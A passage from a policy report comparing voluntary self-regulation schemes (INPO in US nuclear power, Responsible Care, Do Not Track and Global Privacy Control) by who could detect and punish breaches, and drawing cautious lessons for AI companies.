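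Devanney gives the regulator little credit, but King and Lenox draw on research by Joseph Rees that gives it a lot. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a threat that INPO could use against members that ignored it. INPO has twice shown the NRC its confidential assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown. Although this happened only twice, every utility knew afterwards that INPO might share a bad grade with the NRC. Government regulation also limited competition between utilities, so a company that spent more on safety had less reason to fear losing business to one that spent less.

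Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. NucNet reports that in 2000 about 75% of plants had the best possible result on every NRC indicator and inspection finding, and that performance has improved since then.

It is much harder to show that INPO caused the improvement. The NRC's rating system began in 2000, 21 years after INPO, so no ratings exist from before the inspections. And because INPO inspects every US plant, researchers can't compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. Even *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's own trade body, NEI, credits a strong regulator, the utilities' own safety culture and a new focus on the most serious risks alongside INPO. Major accidents are also so rare that decades without one are limited evidence about any single safeguard.

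INPO never replaced government regulation. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such organisation would have to supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

### Who could see, who could punish and who was hurt

| Rule | Who could see a breach | Who could punish it | Whether members shared the damage | Result |
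| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do Not Track | Outsiders, in part, by testing websites | Almost nobody | No | Most websites ignored it |
| Global Privacy Control | Researchers and regulators, in part, by testing websites | State governments | No | Partial compliance |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Hardly anyone, since the pollution code set no limits | The trade association, which expelled nobody | Yes, through the industry's reputation | Members improved no faster than others |
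| INPO | Peer inspectors, and the regulator if INPO told it | Peers, insurers and the regulator | Yes, through money and reputation | Safety improved, but INPO's share is unclear |

The Bhopal disaster hurt every chemical company's reputation, but each company could leave the expensive work to others and still benefit if the industry's image recovered. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) identifies this kind of free riding as a basic problem for self-regulation. Leading AI companies would also suffer if a rival caused a disaster, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that this alone won't make them careful.

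Penalties made more of a difference, even where companies didn't share the damage. Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control are similar requests sent in almost the same way, so comparing them comes closest to showing the effect of enforcement alone. But the NRC had a few dozen utilities to watch, while thousands of websites have to comply with Global Privacy Control, and a regulator that brings a few cases a year can't deter them all.

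A voluntary programme can also last without working. Responsible Care continued after research found no benefit from it, and a company can stay in such a programme for decades if membership demands little. INPO is still active too, and it prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) jointly with the regulator, the NRC. Only INPO combined demanding standards with inspectors who understood the work and a credible threat of punishment. It also had few members, shared liability and weak competition, and one case can't show which of these conditions were necessary. AI companies are few as well, but they compete much harder than regulated utilities did.

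These cases cannot show how often voluntary rules fail. They were chosen because their enforcement differed, so the share that failed would mostly reflect that choice. They are also unusually well known, because researchers write more about rules that followed a disaster or collapsed in public than about dull technical conventions that companies have followed for years without argument. A fair estimate would need a list of voluntary rules drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out.
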